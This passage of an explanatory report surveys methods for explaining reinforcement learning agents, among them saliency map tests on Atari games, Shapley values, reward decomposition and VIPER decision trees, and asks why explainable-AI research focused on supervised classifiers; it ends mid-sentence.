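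Thirty-one students then watched a hint-reading agent and a control agent play Breakout and judged which had the more robust strategy. The share who correctly chose the control agent rose from 35.5% after the plain videos to 58.1% after they had also seen the maps. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

This test is good evidence that the method can find a misleading feature. But its agents learned by supervised learning, from examples of the expert's moves, and the method was used to find which pixels affected their next move. The test therefore covered the kind of explanation that carries over most easily from supervised learning to sequential decisions.

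In the game Ms. Pac-Man, the maps alone could not explain the agents' behaviour. Some partly trained agents kept running into ghosts, and their maps showed that the ghosts had little effect on their choices. This led the researchers to check the reward function, which explained the behaviour because being caught brought a reward of zero instead of a penalty. They concluded that satisfying explanations of agents would need many techniques.

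Even a change in the outputs is harder to interpret for some agents. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out that the outputs of an agent that learns action values reflect both how good the current state is and how good each action is. Suppose that blurring a patch of the image at the fork lowers both action values by 1, from 4 and 6.3 to 3 and 5.3. The patch could look important because the outputs changed, but the agent still goes right, and the gap between the two values is still 2.3.

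### Changing the game to test the claims

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were also impossible to test, such as a claim that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

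Atrey and colleagues propose stating such claims in three parts: something on the screen is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise it, and this produces a certain behaviour. A researcher can then change the game to test the claim. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets a researcher move a brick or an enemy directly. Moving an enemy produces another legitimate position, whereas blurring pixels can produce a screen that the game could never show.

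They trained their own agents on two games and tested three claims, each with three kinds of saliency map.

In Breakout, the saliency map highlighted the tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, shifting the bricks and tunnel sideways should move the highlighted area with them. But shifting them left made the tunnel less salient, and shifting them right made it more salient. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. The tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its location, so it was poor evidence of a general skill of aiming at tunnels.

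The second claim came from Amidar, a game in which the player has to cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every few steps.
- They replaced it with random numbers every few steps.
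- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They made it count down from 3,000.

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early. Yet the saliency of the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in the unaltered game, and differences in saliency were only weakly correlated with differences in reward (0.04 to 0.27). So the maps seem to have correctly identified the score as important to the agent, but they didn't show how it mattered or when the agent was about to play badly. The map of the fork has the same limitation, since it can mark the prize correctly without showing what the agent gains or risks by going there.

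Third, enemies in the videos seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it without other evidence. Their experiments cover only two games and one training algorithm, and they don't refute what Greydanus and colleagues reported about different agents. But they show that a convincing interpretation of a saliency map can be wrong, and that researchers had rarely tested such interpretations.

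### An agent with no general reason to report

These tests check whether an explanation of an agent is correct. The Charles River Analytics team, also funded by DARPA, came to suspect that its agent's behaviour could not be explained in the terms people wanted. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* describes how the team used DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, to train an agent to play Amidar. The agent usually finished all or most of the first level, and sometimes headed towards an enemy and turned away at the last moment.

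The team wanted to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have kept going". But when the researchers changed one thing in the game at a time, the agent's responses made no sense. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the agent instead of their explanation program. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other places. The agent's score plummeted each time, even though a board without enemies should be easier.

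The team concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for other situations. They compared the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and can't say what he would have done in a different scene. They called the agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable".

That goes a little too far, because one can still explain why the agent turned west. Training had rewarded that move in that situation, and one could also find the pixels that triggered it. But the agent had no reason that would carry over to similar situations, such as avoiding enemies. The same could be true at the fork. An agent that has memorised "go right" might still do so after somebody removes the prize. Comparing 6.3 with 4 would then explain why training produced the habit, but it wouldn't describe what the network computes. A saliency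 map that left the prize dark would be correct in that case.

The researchers say that reinforcement learning need not be this brittle. They compared DQN with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. In CoinRun, a game designed to provide many different training environments, PPO succeeded in 90% of new environments after training on 10,000, compared with 80% for DQN. In a simpler task, balancing a pole from unfamiliar starting positions, PPO lasted the full 500 steps in 92% of tests and DQN in 82%. But every algorithm they tried did badly in changed environments if it had trained in only one.

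Classifiers memorise too, as the networks trained on shuffled labels did. Testing a classifier on new photographs exposes the memorisation, whereas researchers often test an agent in the same game it trained on, where a memorised routine keeps working. The Amidar results from the two projects aren't fully independent, since David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts worked on both, but the projects studied agents trained with different algorithms.

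### Shapley values for agents

Recent work has tried to adapt a standard attribution method to agents. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) object that earlier researchers had applied SHAP to a policy or a value function without working out what the results meant. Their longer paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), distinguishes between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and a prediction of the outcome.

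The fork can illustrate all three. Suppose the layout is mirrored in half of all episodes, and the agent always heads for the prize. In this episode the prize is on the right. Now hide from the agent, at the fork only, which side the prize is on:

| What one explains | With the side known | With the side hidden | Credit for knowing the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the probability of going right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
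| Outcome: the return the agent can expect | 6.3 | 5.15 | 1.15 |
| Prediction: an observer's forecast of the return | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |

Without the information, the agent goes the wrong way half the time and averages (6.3 + 4) / 2 = 5.15. The forecast doesn't change, because an observer who assumes the agent can see the prize expects 6.3 in either layout. SHAP applied to the value function gives the last row, and a user could easily take the zero to mean the prize's position didn't matter.

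For states with several features, Beechey and colleagues first define how the agent acts when it knows only the features in a set $C$:

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\, \pi(a \mid s')$$

The policy $\pi_C$ averages the agent's action probabilities over the states that share the known values $s_C$, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. For outcomes, the quantity to be explained is the expected return if the agent follows $\pi_C$ whenever it is in state $s$ and its normal policy everywhere else. For predictions, it is the average of the forecasts, weighted in the same way as the action probabilities. The ordinary Shapley formula then divides each quantity among the features.

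The three explanations can differ. In a game of noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect agent always draws, so the forecast is always zero. The prediction method therefore gives every square zero credit, even when the opponent is about to complete a line. The outcome method gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, which show where the agent must block. In another example, a road sign directs a vehicle to the right at a junction where both routes are equally long. The sign gets credit for the vehicle's behaviour but none for the outcome.

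Information can even have a negative value. Beechey and colleagues found that giving a simulated taxi agent the destination lowered its expected return when it hadn't yet picked up its passenger. An agent given the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive to the destination with an empty cab.

As with SHAP for classifiers, the results depend on what "missing" means. One could instead assume that the vehicle at the junction follows the sign's arrow when the arrow is visible, chooses at random when it isn't, and ignores the distance on the sign. The arrow then gets all the credit for the turn. If the vehicle can work out which way to go from either the arrow or the distance alone, the two share the credit equally.

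The method also assigns credit only to features of the state. At the fork, it gives a value of 1.15 for seeing the prize's side. The rewards, the hazard and the discount factor all enter that calculation, but the result doesn't show that the agent is trading an expected loss of 1.8 for a gain of 8.1. The evidence for the method so far comes mostly from small games, where Beechey and colleagues judge the results partly by whether they match human intuition.

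Exact calculation also works only for small games. A 16-square version of Minesweeper has about 175,000 states and 65,536 subsets of features, and Beechey and colleagues place it near the limit of what is feasible. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces a faster approximation called FastSVERL, designed to handle dependencies between the steps of an episode, data from policies other than the one being explained, and agents that keep changing as they learn.

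## How far supervised learning dominated, and why

FastSVERL, which quickly approximates Shapley values for reinforcement learning agents, appeared eight years after SHAP gave researchers a practical way to estimate them for ordinary prediction models. The wider literature on explaining these agents also started later than the literature on explaining classifiers, and it is much smaller.

### Counting the papers

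Jacovi collected 5,199 papers on explaining AI published up to 2022. Bekkemoen found 189 studies on explaining reinforcement learning agents, almost all from 2017 to mid-2022. The second number is 3.6% of the first, but the comparison is rough because the two researchers counted differently.

Jacovi first searched for papers whose title and abstract contained at least two of 20 terms, such as "interpretability", "feature importance" and "saliency". Jacovi then added papers from curated lists and papers that the first batch cited. None of the terms refers to agents, policies or reinforcement learning, while "saliency" and "feature attribution" name techniques best known from work on classifiers. Bekkemoen's review came out too late for the collection, but its title and abstract contain only one of the terms, "explainability", so it would have failed the keyword test. The same is true of the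 position paper by Krajna and colleagues, although either could still have been added in the later steps.

Bekkemoen searched for "reinforcement learning" together with broader terms, including "transparent" and "black box", then excluded studies without peer review, studies of several agents learning together, and studies in which explainability was only a by-product. The review covers only about five years, because other reviews had already covered the few earlier studies. Jacovi used a much looser definition that included any research on developing or using explanations of AI, including work in medicine, law and psychology.

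These differences push the percentage in opposite directions. Bekkemoen's strict rules make it too low. But Jacovi acknowledges that the collection probably misses many papers, especially less-cited ones, and this makes it too high. Other assumptions give other results:

| Studies on explaining RL agents | Papers on explaining AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 189, from Bekkemoen | 5,199, from Jacovi | 3.6% |
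| 378, if Bekkemoen's rules excluded half of them | 5,199 | 7.3% |
| 189 | 18,254, from Suh and colleagues | 1.0% |

The share stays below a tenth in every row. Saulières's 2025 survey covers more than 250 papers, but the wider literature had also grown by then.

Citations also suggest that supervised learning dominated. The LIME and SHAP papers were cited most, with 1.4% and 1.0% of the citations that the computer science papers in Jacovi's collection made to other computer science papers. Eight of the ten most cited papers present ways to explain or visualise prediction models. The other two, by Doshi-Velez and Kim and by Miller, are about explanation in general, and none of the ten is about agents. But together they received only 6.5% of the citations, so the list can't show what the other 93.5% were about. The ranking is also partly circular, because papers that Jacovi found by searching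 for "saliency" are likely to cite the paper that introduced saliency maps.

A fairer measure would sort one set of papers by the task of the model they explain. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) did this for 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. Its categories were classification, regression (predicting a number), policy learning and "other". Feature importance was the most common type of explanation, and most of the methods explained single predictions. This doesn't quite measure supervised learning's share, because a method can also explain a single action of an agent.

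Nauta and colleagues also searched only for titles containing forms of "explain", "explanation" or "interpret". This excludes *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, the best-known paper on saliency maps for agents, but also the paper on integrated gradients.

*A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Terms of Different Application Domains and Tasks* sorts 137 studies by task. It lists 24 under supervised tasks, 27 under image processing and 36 under decision support. It has no category for reinforcement learning (RL), and deep RL appears only as one entry in a long list of neural network models. Some of the smaller categories, such as automated manoeuvring in aviation, could include studies of agents.

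Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, searched for papers on explaining reinforcement learning (RL) agents and found 520 results. After removing duplicates and reading titles and abstracts, they had 69 candidates, of which only 20 were relevant. Many of the rejected papers mentioned RL while describing AI in general and then explained an ordinary classifier. Others used RL to explain a classifier. Wells and Bednarz found five more papers by following references, for a total of 25.

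The gap is smaller for agents that don't learn by trial and error. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) covers expert systems and machine learning most often, but it also lists robots, strategy games, command training and computer-controlled game characters. Wells and Bednarz mention another review, by Sule Anjomshoae and colleagues, of 62 papers on explaining goal-driven agents and robots. Researchers had been explaining agents since at least Johnson's simulated pilot in 1994, but few of those agents had learned their behaviour through rewards.

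These counts do not prove that researchers neglected RL, because they don't include RL's share of all machine learning papers in the same years and at the same conferences. If that share was only 4%, the 3.6% found in these counts would be about what one would expect, and the question would be why machine learning itself was mostly supervised. If it was 15%, the shortfall would be large.

### Classification came first

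Bekkemoen names the 2012 breakthrough in image classification as a main reason for the renewed interest in explainable AI. Successes in reinforcement learning soon followed, and Bekkemoen lists Atari games in 2013, Go in 2016, poker in 2017 and StarCraft II in 2019. Deep RL agents had already been playing Atari games for more than two years when Ribeiro and colleagues released LIME in early 2016.

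In classification too, research on explanation took some years to follow success. Nauta and colleagues found only 5 relevant papers from 2014 and 3 from 2015 at the twelve conferences they surveyed. Steady growth began in 2016, about four years after the breakthrough in classification. Wells and Bednarz found 4 papers on explaining RL agents from 2017, 6 from 2018 and 15 from 2019. The jump in 2019 also came about four years after the 2015 journal article that made the Atari results famous.

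Judging by these figures, work on explaining agents started late mainly because there were no impressive agents to explain earlier. This inference rests on two small sets of papers, and older papers may have used different words in their titles. A later start also can't fully explain why the literature on agents was still so much smaller in 2022.

Part of the remaining difference could come from who used the systems. Jacovi reports that the number of papers on explaining AI in medicine grew exponentially, with large jumps in 2016, 2018 and 2021. Hospitals have many scans and records with known diagnoses, which suit supervised learning, and their doctors have to decide whether to believe the output. Healthcare accounts for 30 of the 137 studies in the review of application domains, more than any other field.

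RL agents had fewer users who might demand an explanation, such as patients or refused applicants. Of the 25 papers that Wells and Bednarz reviewed, 16 explained agents that played video games, 5 used simple grid worlds and 4 involved robots. Only 2 concerned autonomous vehicles, although Wells and Bednarz had expected more because so many of the papers named driving as an important use.

These figures describe the systems researchers experimented on, not the ones companies had deployed. Researchers also didn't need high stakes to study an explanation method, since much of the work on classifiers used photographs of birds, dogs and zebras.

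### Cheap experiments

From about 2014, a researcher with a new idea for explaining image classifiers could download a trained network and public labelled photographs and start testing the same day. LIME and SHAP were free software that worked on almost any classifier.

The labels also helped with evaluation. If somebody has drawn a box around the dog in each photograph, a program can check how much of a heat map falls inside the box. Among 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, Nauta and colleagues list 62 that compared explanations with what people would expect them to contain. At least one of the 62 explains an agent's actions, so the approach isn't restricted to classifiers, but somebody first has to decide what the right explanation of an action would be. Such comparisons also measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

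Another common test, which 31 of the papers used, removes features one at a time in the order of importance the explanation gives them. If the explanation is right, the network's output should change faster than it does when the features are removed in random order. For a photograph divided into 50 patches, the test needs 51 runs of the network, including one on the intact image.

The same test takes equally little computation for an agent if the researcher only wants to know how the next action changes. Measuring how each removal affects the agent's return takes more, because the return varies by chance and she has to play many episodes at each stage. With 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, the 51 stages require 5.1 million runs of the network, plus a simulator to produce the next state each time.

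RL researchers also had shared test problems, including a standard collection of Atari games from 2013, but they often lacked trained agents to study. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Felipe Such and colleagues observed that researchers had put much more effort into improving agents' scores than into understanding what the agents had learned. They attributed this partly to the heavy computing requirements and practical difficulty of running deep RL on a large scale, and released a collection of trained agents to help.

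Reinforcement learning results were also hard to reproduce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained an agent ten times with the same settings, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average results differed significantly. An explanation of what one agent has learned therefore may not apply to another trained with the same settings.

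Cost alone can't explain the field's focus on supervised learning. Laboratories spent heavily on training agents throughout this period, and drawing a saliency map for a trained agent took little extra work. The expense of training probably kept outsiders from studying agents, but it is less clear why the people who already had agents didn't study them more.

### The law and individual decisions

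European law gave companies a reason to explain decisions about individuals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became law in April 2016 and took effect on 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance when people consent, but they can then ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

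The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble, so lawyers and computer scientists disagreed about what the regulation required. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would effectively create a right to explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, replied that people had only a right to general information about how the system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles then argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision, and that a right to such information amounts to a right to explanation. The Court of Justice settled the dispute in February 2025, when it based the Austrian mobile phone customer's right to an explanation on Article 15.

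Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right. When an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to help make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the first now begin on 2 December 2027, the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026. Since Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, it will probably have little practical effect before then.

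All these provisions concern one decision about one person, so they suit methods such as LIME or counterfactual search rather than a summary of how a robot behaves over a whole day. This fit alone doesn't show that the law pushed researchers towards supervised learning.

The dates don't support that very well. Simonyan and colleagues published their saliency maps in 2013, and LIME came out two months before the GDPR became law. Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, but that duty didn't lead to a comparable research field. The court's ruling and Article 86 are too recent to have shaped the literature that Jacovi and Bekkemoen counted.

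The choice of applications doesn't support the idea that legal duties steered the field either. If they had, one would expect many studies on lending and criminal justice. The review of application domains lists 3 studies on finance and 3 on the judicial system, out of 137. According to the review, researchers had paid less attention to these fields than to healthcare and industry. Some of the 24 studies it lists under supervised tasks may have used loan data as an example, so the true number for finance is probably a little higher.

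Jacovi's citation figures suggest that few computer scientists in the field drew on legal scholarship. One paper, *Accountable Algorithms*, received 44.4% of their citations to law papers. The percentages for the ten most-cited law papers are consistent with a total of only 54 such citations. That total probably misses some legal work, because the database assigns fields automatically and lists Goodman and Flaxman's paper under mathematics.

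The law also doesn't distinguish between kinds of machine learning. If a bank used an RL agent to adjust customers' credit limits, the GDPR would still apply. The reviews by Bekkemoen, Krajna and colleagues, and Wells and Bednarz are about agents, and all three mention the GDPR in making the case for explaining AI. Bekkemoen describes it as giving individuals a right to explanations of all automated decisions, which goes further than Article 22. Researchers working on supervised learning and those working on agents can both cite the regulation in their introductions, and it may have encouraged companies to fund them, but there is little sign that it made one group larger than the other.

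### Early papers as a template

The first popular methods may have shaped later researchers' idea of what an explanation should look like, as the definitions in some of the reviews suggest. Nauta and colleagues include policy learning among their tasks, yet they define the thing to be explained as a model that takes data as input and predicts the corresponding output. Krajna and colleagues argue that RL needs its own kind of explanation, but for their paper they define explainability as a technical understanding of the connection between a model's inputs and outputs. Under either definition, one could explain every step an agent took without mentioning its reward function.

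*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, lists two on reinforcement learning, one by Erika Puiutta and Eric Veith (2020) and one by Alexandre Heuillet and colleagues (2021). According to Krajna and colleagues, both relied on concepts developed for explainable AI in general. They also complain that most reviews of explainable AI had dealt almost exclusively with supervised learning.

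It is harder to show that the template held back research on agents. Wells and Bednarz sorted their 25 papers by purpose, with some papers in more than one group. Ten were about summarising an agent's policy, 9 used visualisation, 7 dealt with collaboration between people and agents, and 5 let users ask questions. Many of the researchers worked on problems that don't arise for a single prediction. If the early papers had fixed everyone's idea of an explanation, most of these researchers would have adapted heat maps and feature scores instead.

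LIME's use as a template can explain why others wrote about classifiers after 2016, but not why Ribeiro and colleagues chose them in the first place.

### A harder problem

Krajna and colleagues attribute the small number of papers on reinforcement learning (RL) to credit assignment, delayed rewards and data that are not independent. But their argument is about the nature of RL, not how researchers chose their topics, so it doesn't show that researchers avoided RL because it was difficult.

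The loss of independent data seems the weakest of these reasons. It makes an agent harder to train, but the standard methods explain a model after training. With the same weights, a model has the same gradient at a given input whatever data it learned from. SHAP does depend on which inputs are typical, and for an agent this depends on the policy. That complicates one family of methods but doesn't prevent anyone from drawing a saliency map.

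Delayed rewards and credit assignment matter more, because they make it harder to choose which alternatives an explanation should compare with what the agent did. A refused loan applicant usually has one alternative in mind, getting the loan. An agent that can choose among three actions at each of ten steps has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences of actions, so there are 59,048 alternatives to the one it took. An explanation method has to find the few that would interest someone. Wells and Bednarz similarly say that an explanation will often have to cover a group of related actions, such as three moves that together avoided a penalty.

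They also mention a difficulty missing from Krajna and colleagues' list. People label a classifier's training examples, so the data already link inputs to words such as "zebra" or "will default". An RL agent usually learns without human labels. Its actions may have names, such as "left" and "fire", but nothing in its training links a situation and an action to a phrase like "escaping from the ghost", so somebody has to supply those words afterwards.

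In other ways agents are easier to explain than loan decisions. A researcher can return a game to an earlier state, change one thing and continue, as Johnson did with his simulated pilot and Atrey and colleagues did with Atari games. A bank can rerun its scoring program with a different income, but it can't go back and give a refused applicant the loan to see whether she repays. The designers of an agent also wrote down the reward, so they know what the training was meant to achieve.

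Difficulty also can't explain why researchers were slow to apply the classifier methods to agents, which was the easy part. They could have used LIME to explain an agent's next action as soon as LIME came out. If difficulty had been the only obstacle, many simple papers of this kind should have appeared in 2016 and 2017, with better methods following much later. Wells and Bednarz found only 4 papers of any kind from 2017 and none from earlier years.

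### Testing the funding explanation

Funding does not seem to explain why researchers studied classifiers, though DARPA's assignments allow only a partial test. DARPA split its teams' assignments between data analysis and autonomous agents, and six of the 14 (43%) concerned agents. If the field had followed DARPA's priorities, research on RL agents would have made up roughly that share of the papers, but its actual share was probably below a tenth.

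So DARPA didn't cause the imbalance, and it may have reduced it. Bekkemoen chose to start the review in 2017 partly because the programme began that year. But eleven teams could have written only a small part of a literature of 5,199 papers, and the test doesn't cover other sources of money. Companies that sell credit scores or medical imaging software had good reasons to pay for research on classifiers. Paper counts don't measure how much they spent on it compared with research on agents.

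The dates and counts are well documented, but researchers' motives mostly aren't. Apart from Such and colleagues' remarks about cost, hardly any of the evidence comes from researchers explaining why they or their colleagues did not study agents, so any ranking of the causes is an inference. The most likely account is that classification succeeded first and gave far more people outside the laboratory something to ask about, while free networks and labelled data made it the easiest place to try out an idea. The early papers then reinforced the pattern, and the law gave people another reason to care about single decisions. The difficulty of the problem probably matters most for a kind of explanation that is still rare, which tells a person the future rewards an agent predicts from its current actions.

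## Methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents

Reward decomposition explains an agent's choice by dividing the return it expects into a separate total for each kind of reward. At the fork, where going right is worth 6.3 to the agent and going left 4, the designers could count prizes and damage as two kinds of reward, and the agent would learn a value for each:

| Kind of reward | Going right | Going left | Difference |
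|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes | 8.1 | 4 | +4.1 |
| Hazard | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Total | 6.3 | 4 | +2.3 |

A user can now see that the agent accepts the hazard because the better prize adds 4.1 and the hazard takes away only 1.8.

Earlier researchers had split rewards like this to speed up training. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used the split for explanation. If $C$ is the set of kinds of reward, then

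$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q^\pi_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

They call the list of differences $\Delta_c$ a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. An agent with a dozen kinds of reward would produce too many bars to read easily, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined, and the smallest set of disadvantages that makes each of those advantages necessary.

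Suppose a delivery robot prefers one route to another, with differences of +6 for speed, +4 for battery use, +1 for a smooth floor, −7 for crowding and −1 for noise. Speed alone doesn't outweigh the disadvantages, which add up to 8, but speed and battery use together do. Crowding alone is enough to show that both are needed, because it outweighs speed. The short explanation therefore includes only speed, battery use and crowding.

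Such an explanation is only as good as the component values, and these depend on how the agent learned them. After every step, the algorithm moves $Q_c(s,a)$ towards $r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')$, where $r_c$ is the reward of kind $c$ and $s'$ is the next state. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the next action $a'$:

- drQ uses the action with the highest total over all kinds of reward.
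- HRA (Hybrid Reward Architecture) uses a different action for each kind, whichever is best for that kind alone.
- drSARSA uses the action the agent takes next, which during training is sometimes a random one.

For agents that keep their estimates in a table, drQ's components provably converge to the correct values for the best policy. HRA has no such guarantee, and it failed in a small grid world. The agent stood directly below a treasure, and moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode, but it kept walking into a wall. The gold component's value was calculated as if the agent would later fetch some gold, and the treasure component's as if it would later take the treasure, so waiting appeared to be worth both.

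The bars also exposed faults in agents that performed well, which a single action value would probably have hidden. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, designers add small "shaping" rewards for things like low speed to guide the agent during training. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these rewards determined almost all the agents' decisions, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. In the HRA agent, they found large positive values for components that could only be penalties, and traced the error to the program that adjusted the network's weights.

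*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to agents with separate actor and critic outputs, again mainly to help designers see why training fails. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) lists the method among those available for agents that run wireless networks.

Reward decomposition needs a reward that divides into parts a person can name, so it doesn't work for an agent whose only reward is one point for winning a game of Go. The designers also have to divide the reward before training, so the method doesn't help explain an agent that someone else has already trained. And a total of 8.1 for prizes doesn't show when or how the agent will collect them. Milani and colleagues think people need further explanation before they can act on this kind of information.

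*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) also divides the forecast by time, explaining an action by the outcomes the agent can expect at each step after it. At the fork, going right would bring 0, then −2 on average, then 10, while going left would bring 4 and then nothing. The method learns these forecasts for the actions the agent rejects as well as the one it takes, so a user can compare them. Among methods that explain an action by its expected outcome, Saulières counts 16 that describe future states and 10 that describe rewards.

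### What reward bars did for 124 students

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on people with no background in AI. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Each time, they predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did, along with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither, depending on their group. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

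Participants who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither kind alone significantly improved on no explanation. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086).

The predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved with practice. At some decision points every group did worse than random guessing, for instance when the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Participants with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined. Some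 seem to have tried to use everything they had seen, while people without explanations relied on simple rules, such as that the agent attacks the weakest enemy, and were often right.

The study's reward bars could also be misleading. They often showed large expected penalties for harming friendly units, even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. Once trained, the agent never attacked a friendly unit if it had another option, but Anderson and colleagues had trained it with a form of drSARSA, so its forecasts included the random attacks it had made while learning. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen reward bars.

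### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Policy extraction replaces the agent's network with a simpler model that behaves like it. TREPAN did this for classifiers in 1996. The best-known method for agents is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They mainly wanted policies whose safety a computer can check, so VIPER produces decision trees, which are much easier to check than networks.

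VIPER starts from a trained network and proceeds as follows:

1. It plays some episodes and records the states. In the first round the network chooses the actions, and in later rounds the latest tree does.
2. It labels each state with the action the network would take there, and adds these examples to all the earlier ones.
3. It draws a new training set from the collection, picking a state more often if a mistake there could cost more.
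4. It trains a decision tree on that set with a standard program for supervised learning.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

Letting the tree play in step 1 deals with a problem that TREPAN didn't have. A tree trained only on the network's games would have no examples of the positions that its own mistakes lead to, so one early error could leave it in unfamiliar positions for the rest of the episode.

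The weight in step 3 is the difference between the value of following the network's policy $\pi^*$ and the value of the worst available action:

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

At the fork, the weight is 6.3 − 4 = 2.3. At a junction where the two ways are worth 5 and 4.9, it is 0.1. If both were equally common in the collection, VIPER would sample the fork 23 times as often as the junction.

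Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with an artificial example. An agent in a corridor can get the largest reward by taking a turning near the left end, or one almost as large by going to the right end. A policy of always going left agrees with the best policy everywhere on its route except at the turning, but earns nothing. A policy of always going right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere, but earns nearly the largest reward. Fidelity, the measure researchers used for trees extracted from classifiers, would be far higher for the policy that earns nothing.

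On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved the perfect score of 21. An older method called DAGGER, which follows a similar procedure but treats all mistakes alike, needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. The trees received a handful of numbers that the researchers had extracted from the screen, such as the position and velocity of the ball, rather than the pixels themselves.

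The tree for a simplified version of Pong had only 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. A checking program still found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one node at the top of the tree to cover that case and then proved that the tree never loses. Such a proof would be very hard to get for a neural network.

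But the original network didn't have this fault, so someone who used the tree to explain the network would have reported a weakness that wasn't there. VIPER's trees are therefore more convincing as replacements for networks than as explanations of them. If the tree controls the robot, its rules are the real reasons for what the robot does.

The other limitation is size. For a simulated running animal called the half-cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned about 96% of the network's reward. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts that people can always trace the rules behind an action in such a tree, but argues that deep trees fail Lipton's test of simulatability because people can't do the calculations themselves. Even a single path, with perhaps a dozen conditions on joint angles and speeds, wouldn't explain the purpose of the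 movement. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees also don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

Programmatic policies express the agent's behaviour as a short program, with rules such as "if the ball is above the paddle, move up". People can read and edit such a program. In 2018 Bastani and colleagues noted that an early method of this kind did worse than neural networks even at balancing a pole. Later methods typically need inputs that already describe objects, or a carefully designed set of basic instructions.

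### Showing people the moments that matter

An agent may make thousands of decisions in an hour, most of them unimportant. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, picks out short video clips so that a person can get an impression of the agent without watching all of it. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of a state's importance as

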